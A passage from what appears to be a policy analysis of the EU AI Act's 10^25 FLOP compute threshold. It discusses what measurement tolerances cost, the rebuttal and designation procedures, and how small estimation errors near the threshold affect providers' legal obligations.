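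Tying the tolerance to headroom should save most small developers money, since a company far below the threshold could use a much rougher estimate than the Commission now asks for. The expense would fall mainly on the few companies close to the threshold. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the 1,200 one-hour checks would cost $120,000, which is under 2% of a $7 million training budget. Erben and colleagues also expect major developers to track their compute carefully anyway, because compute is so expensive. However, Casper and colleagues warn that a detailed report to a regulator could expose sensitive information.

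### Rebuttal and designation

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not settle a model's classification on its own, since providers can contest their classification and the Commission can designate smaller models. Small errors near the threshold therefore arguably don't matter much.

But the rebuttal procedure deals with capabilities, not measurement. The European Commission says the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and it will not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt the model. Even if the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider has to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

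Designation doesn't correct a counting error. If the Commission designates a model under the threshold because of its capabilities, the duties start when the provider is told of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the model was actually over the threshold, the duties start from when it crossed. Two equally capable models, one at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other at 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could therefore leave their providers in very different legal positions.

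The rebuttal procedure does make a mistaken notification less harmful. A model barely over 10²⁵ is unlikely to be among the most advanced in late 2026, since Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass that figure. A provider that estimates 9.9 × 10²⁴ but is unsure of the figure could notify the Commission, explain the uncertainty and argue that the model shouldn't count as a systemic risk even if the true total is slightly over 10²⁵.
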